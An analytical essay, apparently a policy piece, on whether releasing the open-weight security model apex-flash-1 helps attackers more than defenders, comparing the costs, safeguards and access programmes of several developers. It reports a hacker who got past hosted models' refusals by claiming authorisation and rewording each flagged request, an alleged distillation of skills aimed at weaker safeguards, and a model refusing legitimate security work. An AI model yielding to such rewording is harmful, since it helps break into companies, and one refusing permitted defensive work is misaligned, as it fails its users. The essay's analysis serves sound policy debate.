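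Mythos Preview sometimes refused Cloudflare's legitimate work, but Cloudflare still wants any similarly capable model to have additional safeguards before general release. It found Mythos Preview's own refusals too inconsistent to rely on. People who download a model can leave such additional safeguards out.

Low prices help attackers too, especially those who don't care which company they break into. Suppose that one in 1,000 websites has a flaw that the model can recognise, and that an attempt on any website costs as much as an average attempt in Cantina's test, with the same success rate on the vulnerable ones. The model's cost per successful break-in would be 1,000 times its cost per solved task:

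$$1000 \times \$1.74 = \$1{,}740 \text{ with Opus 5}$$

$$1000 \times \$0.06 = \$60 \text{ with apex-flash-1}$$

A lower price could make many break-ins profitable that would otherwise lose money. A defender with one expense app gains much less from it, because it tests only its own app and its main cost is usually people's time.

Supporters of open weights reply that hosted models don't stop attackers either. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with little skill who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that the work was authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus flagged nine violations of its usage policy and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Each time, he reworded the request and got what he wanted.

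Uren takes this as evidence that nobody can distinguish legitimate security work from crime without knowing who is asking and why. He calls keeping dangerous models away from criminals an unwinnable battle and wants governments to focus on securing their systems instead.

Uren's case is strong evidence against relying on a model to judge a story it can't check, but weaker evidence against checking users' identities, which the hacker's models apparently didn't require. Temporary restrictions can also be useful. The British institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, and RabbitMQ took almost 12 weeks to publish repairs for the flaws Apex had found. A few months' head start is enough time for many such repairs if defenders use it.

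### Misuse that Anthropic observed

Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the attackers were small groups or individuals doing work that would once have needed a team. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. A group in China that included two university students ran vulnerability research around the clock. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

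A Russian-speaking espionage group found authorisation flaws in camera-streaming services and used them to watch people's live video. These flaws are the same kind as the missing check in the expense app, and they belong to the main category in Cantina's training data.

None of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique. Anthropic argues that AI has mainly made the labour cheaper, so attackers can profit from targets that were previously not worth the effort. It reports break-ins that took two to three hours.

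The report provides little evidence of how often attackers use open models, because Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such misuse is. The period the report covers ended only days after Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, and more than a month before apex-flash-1 appeared.

It contains evidence for both sides of the dispute. The activist ran his campaign for a month on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, who paid for the tokens, so a cheaper model would have offered him little. But Anthropic could detect these attackers, ban their accounts and share information about them. Cantina can't do any of this to people who run apex-flash-1 on their own servers.

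A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system used local models, so closing the consultant's account didn't affect the parts already in operation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). This case involved surveillance rather than hacking, but an account ban wouldn't stop a hacker with a local model either.

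Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. This is only modest evidence that their safeguards work, because Mythos had few users, all vetted, and Fable was available for only three days in June and then again from July.

Anthropic alleges that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's security skills by collecting its solutions to security problems, a method known as distillation. It says Fable's safeguards degraded the results, so Z.ai switched to Opus 4.6 and the top model of another American company because it considered their safeguards weaker. If this account is right, good safeguards seem to make some difference, but they may just lead people to use another provider.

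Anthropic also warns that a model's safeguards do not carry over to a model distilled from it. If so, some of a model's skills can reach open models even when its own weights are closed. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the Chinese government has called similar accusations by US agencies groundless.

### What other developers released

Developers of models with strong security skills made very different choices in 2026:

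| Model | Who can use it | Main limits on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber | Approved users | Identity checks, monitoring, rules on use |
| Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | Approved customers | Available only inside MDASH |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Anyone | Two-week delay, trained refusals |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone | Removal of security data from training |
| Cantina's apex-flash-1 | Anyone | None reported |

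OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue gives access to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the external filters that screen ordinary users' requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable.

The tiers differ widely in how many of the most sensitive requests they complete. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% of these requests through Daybreak Blue and 1.5% with the filters on, so almost all of the refusals came from the model itself. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the older model in Daybreak Red, completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The test measures whether a model complies with a request, not whether its answer is correct.

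OpenAI verifies members' identities, monitors what they do and makes them attest that their use is legitimate. Since September, individual members have also needed a physical security key to log in. But the checks aren't always demanding. Justicz told Fernholz he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence.

On 5 November OpenAI added a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber (Fernholz calls it ChatGPT Cyber), to Daybreak Red. In its *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement, OpenAI says it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. That addresses a weakness, since DeepSeek's open model sometimes strayed from its assignments in A Security's test. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find 948 potential flaws in the Linux kernel for $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 each before confirmation. Only "thousands" of professionals belong to Daybreak, so most defenders still don't have such a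 model.

Google also restricted its security model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, to trusted defenders, according to *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (The Hacker News, 2026).

Microsoft's model is the closest restricted counterpart to apex-flash-1. The Hacker News reports that it is also a security fine-tune of an existing mixture-of-experts model and has 137 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active.

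Moonshot tried to make publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights safer by weakening the model first. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that the company removed security data from two phases of training before the November release. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions.

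This approach has an advantage over training a model to refuse. A refusal leaves the underlying skill in place, whereas a model that never practised a skill may simply be worse at it. But the reduction was small. If K3.1 Pro had the same independent chance of success at every attempt, two attempts per task would be enough to overtake the unrestricted version's single attempt:

$$1 - (1 - 0.81)^2 \approx 0.96$$

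Real attempts are less independent than this, so the gain from a second attempt would be smaller. The Indian Express reports that K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor even with the filtering. Defenders also lose whatever skill the filtering removes, and someone with suitable data could retrain the model on security tasks.

Moonshot told The Indian Express that it aims not to publish weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. This standard is fairly permissive if the frontier includes restricted models. An open model almost as good as Mythos would meet it and still give most attackers abilities they had never had. A better standard would compare a new model with the best one attackers can already use.

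Unlike Moonshot, Cantina added security training before publishing. Le Fil IA mentions no safeguards, user checks or terms of use apart from the MIT licence. Cantina also published an experimental variant with altered refusal behaviour but did not evaluate it separately.

A model trained on added security data isn't necessarily more dangerous than one whose developer filtered such data out. In BB Arena's test, K3.1 Pro solved 12 labs despite Moonshot's filtering, while GLM-5.3-Flash solved eight. A rule based on how a developer trained a model would treat Cantina more strictly than Moonshot, although Moonshot's model may well be better at hacking.

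Governments may also restrict what developers can publish. In October, China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express. If the final rules covered published weights, companies like Cantina could lose access to future Chinese base models.

### What Cantina added to Flash

Most of the arguments about apex-flash-1 apply equally to GLM-5.3-Flash. Z.ai had already published Flash under the same licence, and people had downloaded it more than 441,000 times a month before Cantina's release. By then, nobody could take back the copies. Cantina added harm only to the extent that attackers can do more with apex-flash-1 than they already could with Flash.

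In Cantina's test, the difference was four tasks out of 60, which could easily be luck. The lower cost may matter more. An attacker who tries 1,000 websites for every vulnerable one would pay about $127 per break-in with Flash and $60 with apex-flash-1. That saving is real but much smaller than the saving from switching from Opus 5 to Flash.

The training's effect on the model's willingness to help attackers is harder to judge, because Le Fil IA gives no refusal rates for apex-flash-1. Flash's refusals already offered little protection, since it refused only 14% of harmful requests after Anthropic altered its weights.

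Attackers also had a better option in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which did much better than apex-flash-1 in BB Arena's test and cost less per solved lab. Attackers already using it would probably have little reason to switch. The release probably also did little to close the gap in difficult exploits, since Cantina lists no memory errors among its training cases.

By the same reasoning, the release has smaller benefits, because defenders could already run Flash privately, keep it permanently and use it without anyone's approval. Cantina gave them, at most, a somewhat better and cheaper version. Supporters can't reasonably credit the release with all the advantages of open weights while attributing all the risks to Flash.

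Comparing each model only with the one before it has a serious weakness, because small steps add up. The four extra tasks were an increase of one ninth. If each new release let attackers exploit a ninth more flaws than the last, seven releases would double the number:

$$\left(\tfrac{10}{9}\right)^7 \approx 2.1$$

Each of the seven developers could truthfully say that its own model had changed little.
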